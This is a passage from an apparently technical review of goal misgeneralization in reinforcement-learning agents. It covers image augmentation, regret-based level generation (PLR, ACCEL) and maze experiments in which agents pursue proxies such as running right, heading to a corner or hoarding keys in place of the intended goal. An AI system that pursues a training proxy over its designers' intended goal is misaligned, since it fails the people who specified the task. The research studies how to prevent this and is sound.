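Chance can also distort tests on new visuals. KAGE-Bench contains nine sets of ten agents trained without filters, and average training success ranged from 0.60 to 1.00 across the sets. Much of this variation probably comes from a few runs that never learned the game. A fall from 0.90 to 0.01 on a new background is too large for chance to explain, but if two visual changes cause drops in success that differ by ten percentage points, their ranking could easily reverse with new runs.

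### Redrawing recorded robot demonstrations

Designers who train robots on recorded demonstrations have no simulator in which to repaint the scene. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *ReShoot*, use a video-generating model instead. The method works as follows:

1. A vision-language model describes the recorded scene and changes one feature of the description, such as the colour of an object.
2. A video model redraws the footage from both cameras to fit the new description, following the outlines in the original frames.
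3. The vision-language model rewrites the robot's instruction to match, so that "black bowl" might become "red metal bowl".
4. The new demonstration keeps the recorded actions unchanged.

Like the robot experiments of Xing and colleagues, this is imitation learning, not RL.

The first robot learned from 43 video demonstrations of putting a red cube on a tray. Kim and colleagues redrew each video with a blue cube instead. In the test, both cubes were on the table and the instruction named the blue one. A policy trained only on the original videos succeeded in 0 of 21 trials, and one also trained on the redrawn videos succeeded in 9.

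The second robot learned four tasks, such as hanging a hollow cylinder on a hook, from 100 demonstrations with black objects. The researchers redrew each demonstration seven times in other colours. Training on these copies raised success on recoloured objects from 0 to 19 of 40 trials (47.5%). The augmented policy succeeded in 57.5% of trials with the original black objects, so it had recovered most of the performance lost to the new colours.

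| Robot and test | Recordings only | With redrawn demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| First robot, original red cube | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| First robot, blue cube beside a red one | 0 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Second robot, original black objects | 21 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Second robot, recoloured objects | 0 of 40 | 19 of 40 |

The drop from 14 to 10 successes on the red cube could be due to chance, but 20 trials are too few to rule out a real decline in performance.

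The experiments do not show whether redrawing works better than ordinary augmentation, because Kim and colleagues did not compare it with colour jitter. They argue that jitter changes the whole image without regard to its meaning. This is a fair objection for the first robot, because jitter could turn a red cube blue while the instruction still said to pick up the red one. For the second robot, colour was irrelevant to the task, so jitter would have been the obvious, easier alternative. The test colours also appeared in the redrawn videos, so the results do not show that the policy would work with unseen colours.

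A simulated test gives some evidence of wider benefits. On LIBERO-Plus, which alters the LIBERO tasks in several ways, replacing half of the training samples with redrawn ones raised success from 82.3% to 85.5%. The largest gain, 22.5 percentage points, came under new camera viewpoints, which the method does not deliberately change. Success did not improve under new lighting, even though the edited descriptions often mentioned lighting. Training on redrawn demonstrations alone gave only 64.3%, so they were useful only alongside the original ones.

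### Mazes that agents memorize

In some games, an agent fails on new levels for reasons that have little to do with irrelevant detail. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) argue this in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, using a version of Procgen's Maze with invisible walls and cheese. The agent can tell almost nothing from the image about which maze it is in. But an agent with memory can identify a training maze by trying to move and noticing where it gets stuck, then follow the route it has memorized.

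They trained such an agent on 128 mazes. It succeeded in 85% of them but did about as well as a random policy on new ones. The agent had still memorized the training mazes, even though everything that distinguishes them was hidden.

In ordinary Maze, the walls identify the maze, so an agent can use them to recall a memorized route, but it also needs them to find a route in a new maze. No transformation can hide the walls for the first purpose and keep them for the second. Changing the colours does not help either, because the agent can still recognize a maze by its shape.

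Zisselman and colleagues compared several methods, including their own, ExpGen, after training on 200 levels of each game. UCB-DrAC uses augmentation, while IDAAC trains the network to discard features that it should not need. A perfect score is 10 in Maze and in Heist, another maze game, where the agent must collect keys. BigFish uses a different scale.

| Method | Maze | Heist | BigFish |
|---|---|---|---|
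| PPO | 5.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| UCB-DrAC | 6.3 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| IDAAC | 5.6 | 3.5 | 18.5 |
| ExpGen with PPO | 8.3 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| ExpGen with IDAAC | 7.8 | 7.2 | 18.5 |

The two invariance methods gained little in the mazes but a great deal in BigFish, where levels differ in the colour of the fish, among other things. The PPO agents scored 9.1 on their training mazes, so they had learned to solve those mazes but not mazes in general.

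ExpGen trains one policy to explore, without any reward for reaching the cheese. At each step, this policy earns

r = log ‖x − x′‖,

where x is a shrunken copy of the current frame and x′ is one of the most similar earlier frames in the episode. The reward is high when the agent reaches a place that looks unlike anywhere it has been. Reaching the cheese ends the episode and stops the rewards, so the explorer learns to avoid it.

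The method also trains ten ordinary agents to earn the game's real reward. In a new level, it follows these agents when enough of them choose the same action. When they disagree, the explorer takes a few steps, which may lead to a place where they agree again.

Exploration carried over to new mazes far better than reward-seeking did. After training on 200 mazes, an agent trained to explore scored 1.7% lower on new mazes than on the training mazes, while an agent trained on the real reward scored 38.8% lower. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that training on a reward favours one particular route, which is easy to memorize, whereas exploring requires much more varied behaviour.

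ExpGen is not a general replacement for invariance. With PPO, it lowered the score in Plunder from 7.8 to 5.5, while IDAAC raised it to 23.3. ExpGen also depends on wandering safely around a new level, and Zisselman and colleagues caution that this could be disastrous where a single wrong action does serious harm.

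## Whether changing only the image can separate a goal from its proxy

Tests like KAGE-Bench measure how well an agent handles visual changes, but not whether augmentation would make an agent that runs to the wall seek the coin instead. There is a fairly simple argument that it would not, though the argument depends on a condition that holds for the proxy "go right" but not for every proxy.

### Why a new look leaves the returns tied

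If every training level is non-distinguishing, a policy π̃ that pursues the proxy earns the best possible return. Transforming only the images leaves the state, dynamics and reward unchanged.

1. A renderer followed by a transformation is just another renderer. If T(o′ | o) is the probability that the transformation turns image o into image o′, the new renderer is O′(o′ | s) = Σₒ T(o′ | o) O(o | s).
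2. Suppose the transformed image still contains everything the proxy-seeking policy needs. Then there is a policy π′ that acts on transformed images exactly as π̃ acted on the originals, so that Σ_{o′} π′(a | o′) O′(o′ | s) = π̃(a | s) for every state s and action a.
3. The dynamics and reward are the same as before, so π′ earns the same return as π̃.
4. Transforming the image cannot raise the best possible return. Pursuing the proxy therefore still earns the maximum, and the reward gives the agent no reason to stop.

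The third step follows from a theorem that Cherepanov and colleagues proved for KAGE-Bench. Let M be the underlying game and M_ξ the same game drawn with visual settings ξ. Let π_ξ be the policy's choices in each state, averaged over the images that the state might produce. The theorem states that

J(π; M_ξ) = J(π_ξ; M),

where J is the expected return. Playing from pictures is equivalent to playing directly from states with the averaged policy.

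The proof proceeds one time step at a time. The renderer draws an image from the state, the policy draws an action from the image, and the environment draws the next state from the old state and the action. The next state doesn't depend directly on the image, so the image can affect the future only through the action. Averaging over the possible images leaves the probabilities of all later states and actions unchanged. The result therefore holds for the return and for anything one can measure from the agent's path, such as how often the agent touches the coin or reaches the wall.

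The theorem covers policies that respond only to the current image. The same reasoning extends to an agent with memory if the averaged policy can depend on the whole history of states and actions. Most augmentation methods transform only stored images, but this makes little difference because the stored rewards still come from levels where going right led to the coin.

Penalizing inconsistency between the original and transformed images, as Raileanu and colleagues do in DrAC, does not help either. A policy that always goes right makes the same choices on both, so its policy penalty is zero.

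However, the theorem describes a policy that is already fixed, so it does not predict which policy training will produce when several earn the same return.

### A junction with one coin

A constructed example makes the argument concrete. An agent stands at a junction and can turn left or right. It earns 1 if it turns towards the coin and 0 otherwise. In training, the coin is always on the right and the backdrop is always blue. Three policies all earn the maximum:

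- go to the coin;
- go right;
- go to the coin if the backdrop is blue, and otherwise go the other way.

The second pursues a goal-level proxy, and the third relies on a visual shortcut. The designer can randomize the backdrop, so that it is blue a quarter of the time, or place the coin on a random side in a fraction α of levels.

| Policy | Original levels | Random backdrop | Coin's side random in a fraction α | Both changes |
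|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go right | 1 | 1 | 1 − α/2 | 1 − α/2 |
| Go to the coin only if the backdrop is blue | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

Random backdrops reduce the third policy's return by three quarters but don't affect that of "go right". Moving the coin lowers the return of "go right" but not that of the third policy. When the coin's side is random, "go right" still reaches the coin half the time, so its loss is α/2 rather than α. If α is 0.1, its return is 0.95.

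A consistency penalty gives the same pattern. Suppose a policy moves right with probability 0.9 on a blue backdrop and 0.1 on any other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between its action distributions on a blue image and on a recoloured copy is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. For a policy that moves right with probability 0.9 on every backdrop, the divergence is 0.

Moving the coin can also create a new shortcut. If the designer draws the levels with the coin on the left in a separate batch and gives them all a red backdrop, while the other levels have a blue one, a policy that goes left on red and right on blue earns 1 without using the coin's position. Xing and colleagues found the same problem with robot cameras, and random backdrops would fix it.

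Changing only the image can separate the goal from the proxy in one way, but it favours the proxy. Suppose a program erases the coin from a fraction β of the images and pastes it on a random side, while the real coin stays on the right. Going to the coin in the picture now earns 1 − β/2, and going right still earns 1. The transformation is invalid because it changes which action is best for a given picture, and training on such images would teach the agent to ignore coins.

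Cutout could have a similar but milder effect when a patch covers the coin. An agent that seeks the coin then has to guess where it is, while an agent that goes right doesn't need to see it. The coin-seeking agent could avoid this disadvantage by going right whenever it saw no coin, but that would mean learning part of the proxy.

### What the agent must see to pursue a proxy

The argument fails when a transformation removes what the proxy requires but keeps what the goal requires. Whether a transformation can do this depends on the proxy. Langosco and colleagues distinguish four kinds of proxy in their experiments: directions, locations, ambiguous visual features, and things that are useful only as a means to the reward.

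| Proxy | What the agent must see to pursue it | Could a transformation hide this and spare the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving right (CoinRun) | Obstacles in the way | No, because reaching the coin requires avoiding the same obstacles |
| Go to the upper right corner (maze with cheese) | The walls and its own position | Probably not, because finding the cheese requires both |
| Go to yellow things (maze with a yellow line) | Colour | Yes, if the agent can still see the line's shape |
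| Collect keys (Keys and Chests) | Keys | No, because opening chests requires keys |

"Keep moving right" is the hardest proxy to remove by changing only the image. The agent needs the image to time its jumps, but not to decide where to go. Langosco and colleagues' agent kept moving right even after passing through the end wall, so it did not seem to need to see the wall either.

Robots that search for named objects face a similar problem. *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object Goal Navigation* (2024) notes that randomizing appearance might correct a simple bias, such as one towards walls of a certain colour, but is "inconvenient" for more intricate ones, such as pens always being on desks. Repainting the desk would leave the pen on it, so a robot that had learned to go to desks would still find every pen in training.

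Crops and shifts are a less clear case because they change position, which location proxies depend on. If the image shows a whole maze, a shift of a few pixels moves the corner, the cheese and the mouse together, so the agent can still find the corner from the outer walls. A crop large enough to hide those walls could also hide the route to the cheese. In KAGE-Bench, crops seem to have prevented agents from learning to judge jumps by removing information that the true task requires.

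Shifting the image can have a very large effect when position in the picture is the only problem. *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization* (2018) describes an agent that solved all its training tasks but only 36 of 1,265 test tasks. It needed to learn translation invariance, which means responding the same way when the scene appears elsewhere in the picture. With augmentation, it solved up to 1,263. The pattern was the same with two learning algorithms.

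In a simple enough game, shifting the image may produce exactly the image of another level, so augmentation has the same effect as building that level. This works only if the right action is the same in both levels. In CoinRun, the image is centred on the character, and shifting it does not move the coin to the other side of the character.

Cutout, which hides parts of the image, might affect the critic more than the actor. The CoinRun critic assigned high value to the end wall and not to the coin, although either would have predicted success in training. If a patch covers the wall but not the coin, the coin is the only visible sign that the end is near. Cutout could therefore train the critic to value the coin, though it would also train it to keep valuing the wall. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a better critic would not necessarily improve the actor as long as the agent could still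 reach every coin by going right.

### The yellow line and the yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues built a maze in which the competing goals are both visual. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random so that no direction or location predicted the reward. They then put the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

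Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on what the designer wanted. If the goal was "reach lines", the agent learned a proxy, but if the goal was "reach yellow things", it generalized correctly. The training reward was consistent with both goals.

The 89% figure may also partly reflect how well the agent could see the two objects. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that shrinking the picture to the agent's 64-by-64-pixel view made line objects invisible about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow.

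They removed these differences by redrawing both objects in pure colours and using only 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends. This also cut training time per agent from 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so visibility did not fully explain the preference.

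An agent on its way to one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often this happens with an invisible object, which an agent seeking the yellow line touched first about 20% of the time. They therefore treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference. They measured skill by episode length, which averaged about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one acting at random.

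They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which here also determined the training levels. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, although several had no preference. Many of the same agents preferred a green line to the gem. When the line was blue, they preferred the gem, and some lost their skill at navigating.

### Colour channels and random seeds

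A computer stores a colour image as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the highest value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel, or both.

A green line does not stand out as an object in the red channel the way a yellow gem does, so an agent that learned to use the red channel will go to the gem. In the green channel, the line and the gem are equally bright and differ only in shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that preferred the green line were those that had learned to use the green channel. An apparent preference for shape may therefore begin with an arbitrary choice of channel.

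They checked this by comparing each agent's choices in two tests. Agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to a red line, as the explanation predicts. But one preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the other. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape.

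The choice of channel depended partly on chance. A blog post about the study *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning* describes two agents whose training differed only in the seed. One preferred the green line and the other the yellow gem, and both navigated as well as before. Of another 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly capable. An experimenter who trained three or five agents could easily miss such cases, or mistake one for the normal result.

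The study also comes closest to testing whether appearance can affect a goal. The original mazes had nine background textures, unevenly spread across the three colour channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced them all with black and trained 100 new agents. Agents trained with the textures had responded very differently to red and green lines, but with black backgrounds the results for the two colours looked much more alike. When the new agents chose between a red line and a green one, they split roughly evenly.

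Changing the background altered which objects the agents pursued, even though the reward, layouts and objects stayed the same. This is evidence against the claim that changing only the image never changes an agent's goal. The experiment did not test augmentation, because the experimenters removed visual variety instead of adding it. They also changed the background in both training and testing, so some of the difference could come from how visible the objects were during testing.

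### What colour augmentation might do in the maze

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the yellow-line agent might need a more diverse environment or a different inductive bias. Colour augmentation could supply that bias, since Raileanu and colleagues say transformations can impose inductive biases such as indifference to colour. No published experiment appears to have trained agents in this maze with colour augmentation and then tested whether they choose the line or the gem. It is still possible to work out which features several transformations would leave for the agent to use.

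Converting the image to greyscale would not be enough to separate the goal from its proxy. The usual conversion weights red by 0.299, green by 0.587 and blue by 0.114. On a scale from 0 to 255, the pure yellow line that the agent trained on and the yellow gem would both have a brightness of 226, and the red line would have a brightness of 76. An agent that learned to seek bright objects would still go to the gem.

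Colour jitter varies the line's hue from image to image, so an agent that goes to yellow things would no longer find the line reliably. But jitter shifts all the colours in an image together, so if the walls always have the same original colour, an agent could in principle still recognize the line by how its colour differs from theirs. A simulator that recoloured only the line would avoid this problem.

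Even that might not produce an agent that seeks lines. The training mazes contain only one object to reach, so an agent could learn to go to whatever is not a wall, the floor or the mouse. That rule would not favor a red line over a yellow gem. The designer could teach the agent that shape matters by adding gems to the training mazes and giving no reward for reaching them, but that is structural randomization.

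Colour augmentation therefore has a reasonable chance of removing the yellow proxy, but it is uncertain what would replace it. Augmentation would also be the wrong choice if the designer wanted the agent to collect yellow things, because it would hide the feature that defines the goal.

### Equal returns do not settle which policy the agent learns

In the junction example, "go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same return however the backdrop varies, but training still arrives at one of them or some mixture. Training changes the network in small steps, so a feature that produces larger early improvements can dominate before the network has learned the alternative. Augmentation could affect which feature dominates even if the returns stay equal.

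*Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) develops this idea for image classification. In its example, most photographs of cows contain grass, so a network trained to detect cows may learn to detect grass and memorize the few exceptions. Blurring black-and-white versions of the photographs would weaken the fine texture of grass much more than the outline of a cow. The network would then be more likely to learn to detect the cow, even though grass and cows would still appear together just as often.

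They analyse a simplified case mathematically. Each image contains one of K useful features, such as a cow facing left or a cow facing right, along with strong noise unique to that image. The network can classify a training image correctly by learning its feature or by memorizing its noise. Let ρₖ be the fraction of images with feature k, n the number of images, σ the strength of the noise, and q a constant of at least 3 that depends on the network. Leaving out a factor common to both, the times that training needs are roughly

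1/ρₖ to learn the feature, and n/σ^q to memorize the noise.

The network therefore fails to learn a feature if ρₖ is much smaller than σ^q/n. For example, if n is 10,000 and σ^q is 100, the threshold is around 1%. The network would then learn a feature that appears in half the images. If a feature appeared in only 0.1% of them, the network would memorize those images instead of learning the feature.

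The augmentation in this model turns each feature into each of the others, as mirroring turns right-facing cows into left-facing ones. There are then nK images, and each feature appears in 1/K of them. With K = 100, each feature has a frequency of 1%, and the threshold falls to about 0.01%.

Shen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a network trained without augmentation can classify every training image correctly and still do little better than chance on new images with rare features. With augmentation, it learns all the features and makes almost no errors. The proof covers a small two-layer network and compares the networks when each first fits its training data.

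The case closest to a goal and its proxy is a misleading feature that appears in many images, like the grass. Shen and colleagues only sketch this case. Early in training, the network's reliance on such a feature grows in proportion to

ρ₊ − ρ₋,

the difference between how often it appears in the two classes. A feature that is equally common in both has no such pull. One that appears mostly in one class may be learned quickly, even if it has nothing to do with what defines the class.

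Their experiment comes closer to the question of tied returns. They took photographs of cats and dogs, 32 pixels high, and added a row of random pixels to some of them. The row was always in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs, so its position revealed the answer. The test photographs had no row, so a network that had relied on it would do badly.

In one version, the row was at height 9 for cats and 22 for dogs, counting from the top. Shen and colleagues then moved it up or down by as much as two pixels on each pass through the training set, so it fell between 7 and 11 for cats and between 20 and 24 for dogs. These ranges do not overlap, so the row's position still revealed the answer every time, and the rest of the photograph was unchanged. Even so, moving the row could raise accuracy on the test photographs.

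This shows that augmentation can weaken a network's reliance on a misleading feature without making the feature less predictive. Random crops, which moved the whole photograph, could raise accuracy further. The results are averages over five training runs.

Another of their experiments suggests that a network can benefit from augmentation without learning a general invariance. A network trained on 25,000 photographs and one altered copy of each did almost as well as one trained on 50,000 separate photographs. A single copy of each photograph is unlikely to teach a network that position never matters, but it may make a useful feature easier to learn.

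It is less clear that this would help in CoinRun. The row of pixels was a visual feature, and moving the row made that feature harder to learn. The proxy in CoinRun, "keep moving right", hardly depends on visual features, so augmentation can do little to make it harder to learn. Colour jitter and random convolution could make the coin harder to recognize, which would favour the proxy. Once the agent collects nearly every coin by going right, its remaining errors are mostly deaths and delays. Correcting them teaches it to avoid obstacles, not to look for coins.

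The theory is more encouraging for proxies that depend on the image, such as the line's yellow colour. But it covers networks trained on a fixed set of labelled images, not agents whose own behaviour determines which images they train on.

### Augmentation and the moved coin

The direct test would be to train CoinRun agents with augmentation, then move the coin and see whether they go to it. No published experiment appears to have done this, although some have trained CoinRun agents with augmentation and others have moved the coin.

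Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues, and Armstrong and colleagues all moved the coin, but none of them used augmentation as a remedy. Armstrong and colleagues' method, ACE, learned from images without rewards, but those images came from levels where the coin had moved, so they contained information that recolouring the original levels could not provide.

Researchers who applied augmentation to CoinRun left the coin at the far right. *Network Randomization* (2019), for example, compared cutout and colour jitter with its own method, which passes images through a randomly changing layer of the network. Cutout and colour jitter slightly improved performance on new levels, and the random layer performed best. Success meant collecting the coin, so an agent that ignored coins and ran to the right-hand wall could have scored just as well.

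CoinRun provides some indirect evidence because it already varies its appearance. According to *Network Randomization*, the original game chooses among 34 backgrounds, 6 ground styles and 5 characters, giving 1,020 combinations. Agents trained on the Procgen version, which also varies its appearance, still ran past the coin. The renderer's variation does not cover everything that random convolution or cropping would change, but this result makes it less likely that more colours alone would solve the problem.

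A proxy may not depend on appearance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found proxies in agents that observe a symbolic grid, which has no colours or textures to augment.

A convincing test would need many training runs per method, because results in the yellow-line maze depended so much on the random seed. It would also have to account for accidental successes, since augmentation might make an agent better at jumping and so lead it to run into more coins without seeking them.

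## How much structural variation is enough

The main objection to structural randomization is that the right variation may be present in training but too rare to affect what the agent learns. Moving the coin in a few levels makes "go right" only slightly worse than "go to the coin". In the junction example, "go right" loses α/2 of its return, so when α is 0.001 it scores within 0.05% of the best possible score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues examined this objection with proofs and with experiments in three maze games.

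### A near-optimal policy with the wrong goal

As before, V(π; θ) is the true return of policy π in level θ. Write Ṽ(π; θ) for its return if the reward were for the proxy instead. Formally, a level is non-distinguishing if

argmax_π Ṽ(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V(π; θ),

where argmax_π stands for the set of best policies. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy π̃ that is best for the proxy falls short by more than C:

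V(π̃; θ) < max_π V(π; θ) − C.

A level counts as distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly on the true goal, so it need not penalize every policy that pursues the proxy. Suppose a mouse should find the cheese, the proxy is "go to the corner", and walls cut the mouse off from the corner but not from the cheese. No policy can reach the corner, so all policies are equally good at pursuing the proxy. The level is distinguishing because some of them ignore the cheese, but it does not penalize a mouse that heads for corners when it can and eats cheese when it can't.

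Training never finds exactly the best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this by assuming that training may yield any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the maximum. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels that are C-distinguishing, with the rest non-distinguishing. They prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy that training might yield pursues the proxy perfectly in every level.

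The proof is short. Let V\*_N and V\*_D be the best possible average returns in the non-distinguishing and the distinguishing levels, and V\* the best possible average over both. Let V_D(π̃) be the average return of the proxy-seeking policy in the distinguishing levels. Then

V_train(π̃) = (1 − α) V\*_N + α V_D(π̃)
≥ (1 − α) V\*_N
= V\* − α V\*_D
≥ V\* − α.

The first line holds because the policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. The second line takes the worst case, where the policy earns nothing in the distinguishing levels. Since no return exceeds 1, the total shortfall is at most α, which is within the tolerance.

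If a share β of the levels after training are distinguishing, the same policy falls short of the maximum on the levels after training by more than βC. For example, if α is 1%, ε is 2%, β is 100% and C is 0.9, a policy that comes within 0.01 of the maximum in training falls short by more than 0.9 afterwards.

The theorem shows only that training may end with the wrong goal. Whether it does depends on inductive biases, which the theorem does not cover. An α just above ε may also not be enough, because a proxy-seeking agent may get some of the reward by accident and so lose much less than α.

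### Training against the worst level

The trouble comes from averaging, which lets a large loss in a rare level disappear among many good results. An alternative is to judge a policy by the level in which its regret is greatest, and to look for the policy that makes this worst regret as small as possible:

min_π max_θ [ max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ) ].

This objective is called minimax regret. It is like a game in which an adversary picks levels to maximize the agent's regret and the agent tries to minimize it. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can always pick levels where the cheese is far from the corner, even if such levels were originally rare.

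Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimax regret rules out policies that pursue the wrong goal. They assume that the agent can observe the whole level, so a single policy can be optimal in every level and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels it may meet later. This bound does not depend on the share α. If the adversary finds levels with slightly less regret than the worst ones, the bound loosens by the difference. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible mixture must be an approximate minimax regret policy.

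The guarantee covers only the levels the adversary can choose. If the level generator can only put the cheese in the corner, every available level is non-distinguishing, and a corner-seeking mouse has no regret for the adversary to exploit.

Rewarding the adversary for the agent's regret works better than rewarding it for the agent's low scores. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) point out in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that an adversary rewarded for low scores will build mazes with unreachable goals, from which an agent learns nothing. Such a maze has zero regret because no policy could have done better. The paper's method trains a second agent alongside the first and estimates regret as the difference between their returns.

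Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed the problem by running an adversary that searched for levels with low returns. For most mixtures of training levels, about 80% of the mazes it stored had unreachable cheese, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

Minimax regret has a weakness when the agent cannot see the whole level. Suppose two mazes look identical to the agent but hide the cheese on opposite sides. No policy can do well in both, so some regret is unavoidable, and a policy can have that much regret in every other level and still satisfy the objective. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* describes how learning can then stagnate because the adversary keeps choosing levels where regret cannot fall any further, and it proposes a refinement of the objective. The problem did not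 arise in the three maze games, where the agent could see the whole level.

### Three mazes without colours

Each maze has 13 by 13 cells, with a wall in about a quarter of them. An episode lasts at most 128 steps. The agent observes a stack of true-or-false grids, one each for the walls, the mouse, the cheese, and so on, so appearance played no part in what the agents learned.

For each game, the researchers wrote one generator for ordinary levels and another for levels that are mostly distinguishing. They mixed the two, with α ranging from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They then tested every agent on levels from the distinguishing generator. The last column of the table gives the share that an agent needed in order to pursue the true goal when its levels came from a fixed mixture. (This form of domain randomization varied the walls and the positions or numbers of objects.)

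| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same cell | Cheese and dish placed separately | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

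Below these shares, the agents' returns on the test levels fell. The agents still did well on ordinary levels, and on the test levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. The failures were therefore mostly goal misgeneralization rather than a loss of skill.

Randomizing 10% of the training levels is a lot in absolute terms. Training for Cheese in the Corner lasted 200 million steps, or roughly 1.5 million levels, so 10% is about 150,000 levels. When 1% of levels, about 15,000, had the cheese placed at random, the agents still learned to go to the corner.

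Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with a share of 0.1% gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued past 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, because more training should reduce ε. At smaller shares, fixed sampling still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

### How PLR and ACCEL find the rare levels

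In practice no one can search every level for the worst one. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) approximates the adversary with a buffer, a stored list of levels on which the agent seems to have high regret. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, developed the version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used. It repeatedly does one of two things, chosen at random:

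1. It generates new levels and lets the agent play them without learning from them. It estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps the levels with the highest estimates.
2. It draws levels from the buffer, trains the agent on them and updates their estimates.

The agent therefore learns only from levels in the buffer. Jiang and colleagues prove that if this process reaches an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the choice of levels can improve, the agent's policy has minimax regret. If the agent also learned from random levels a fraction 1 − p of the time, its worst-case regret could exceed the minimum by as much as 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and half of the training on random levels, this bound allows an extra regret of 1, the largest possible, so it guarantees nothing. Real training may also never reach the equilibrium.

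PLR can only replay levels that the generator has already produced. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which also makes new levels by editing old ones. After training the agent on a level from the buffer, ACCEL makes a few random changes to the level, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the edited version if the agent's estimated regret there is high. The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so one useful level leads to many more.

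Both methods were developed to make agents more capable, and their developers did not test for wrong goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that both methods usually trained agents on distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of generated levels were distinguishing, while fixed sampling needed 10%. Some regret-based methods worked at even lower shares.

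The most successful combination was ACCEL with exact regret, computed by solving each maze with a separate program. It was robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to 0.001%. At that share, the settings for Cheese in the Corner imply that the generator supplied only about 16 distinguishing levels during all of training. ACCEL copied and varied those levels until they made up much of what the agent trained on.

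In the two cheese games, a training run took about 80 minutes with PLR or ACCEL and 40 with fixed sampling, because the agent has to play extra levels for the estimates. But doubling the length of fixed sampling would not have closed the gap at the lowest shares, since even a sevenfold increase achieved little in Cheese on a Dish.

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls and the mouse but could not move the cheese out of the corner. In other experiments, where edits could put the cheese anywhere, agents trained with ACCEL learned the right goal even if the generator never produced a distinguishing level. When edits reset the cheese to the corner as often as the generator would have put it there, ACCEL did worse than in the main experiments, because most edited copies of a distinguishing level were no longer distinguishing. Edits are thus another way for the designer to supply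 goal-relevant variation, and the method is not fully automatic, because someone has to write an edit that moves the cheese.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

Outside a simple maze, a designer can rarely compute the best possible return. The practical estimate in these experiments was

Ĝ(θ) = (highest return the agent has ever had in level θ) − (its latest average return there).

Suppose a mouse has played a level several times and gone to the corner each time, never touching the cheese. Its highest return and latest average return are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret may be close to 1. The estimate can reflect a missed reward only if the agent has obtained that reward at least once.

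Researchers knew of this difficulty before anyone applied these methods to wrong goals. Jiang and colleagues proposed a similar estimate to replace one that depended too heavily on the agent's current policy. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) points out that this newer estimate needs enough attempts at a level for the highest return to be a good guide. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), bad estimates can make the generator overlook informative levels or concentrate on levels where the agent does badly by chance.

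The practical regret estimate was good enough to help in the cheese games but not in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse with it than fixed sampling. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of chests in the distinguishing levels. When a maze has only three chests, an agent is unlikely to open all three quickly by luck, so its best return stays low and the estimated regret is small. With ten chests, a lucky episode is more common and leaves a large gap between the best and average returns. The estimate was therefore higher for ordinary levels, and ACCEL filled its buffer with edited copies of them. PLR was less affected, probably because it doesn't make edited copies of levels.

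ACCEL succeeded in the same game when it used exact regret. The failure therefore came from the regret estimate rather than the objective, but a designer who cannot solve the levels has to rely on the estimate. The levels where an agent with the wrong goal loses the most may also be the ones where it never discovers what it is missing.

### Cheese confined near the corner

In a further test, the researchers restricted the cheese in the distinguishing training levels to a c by c square of cells around the corner, and they varied c. In the test levels, the cheese could be anywhere in the maze.

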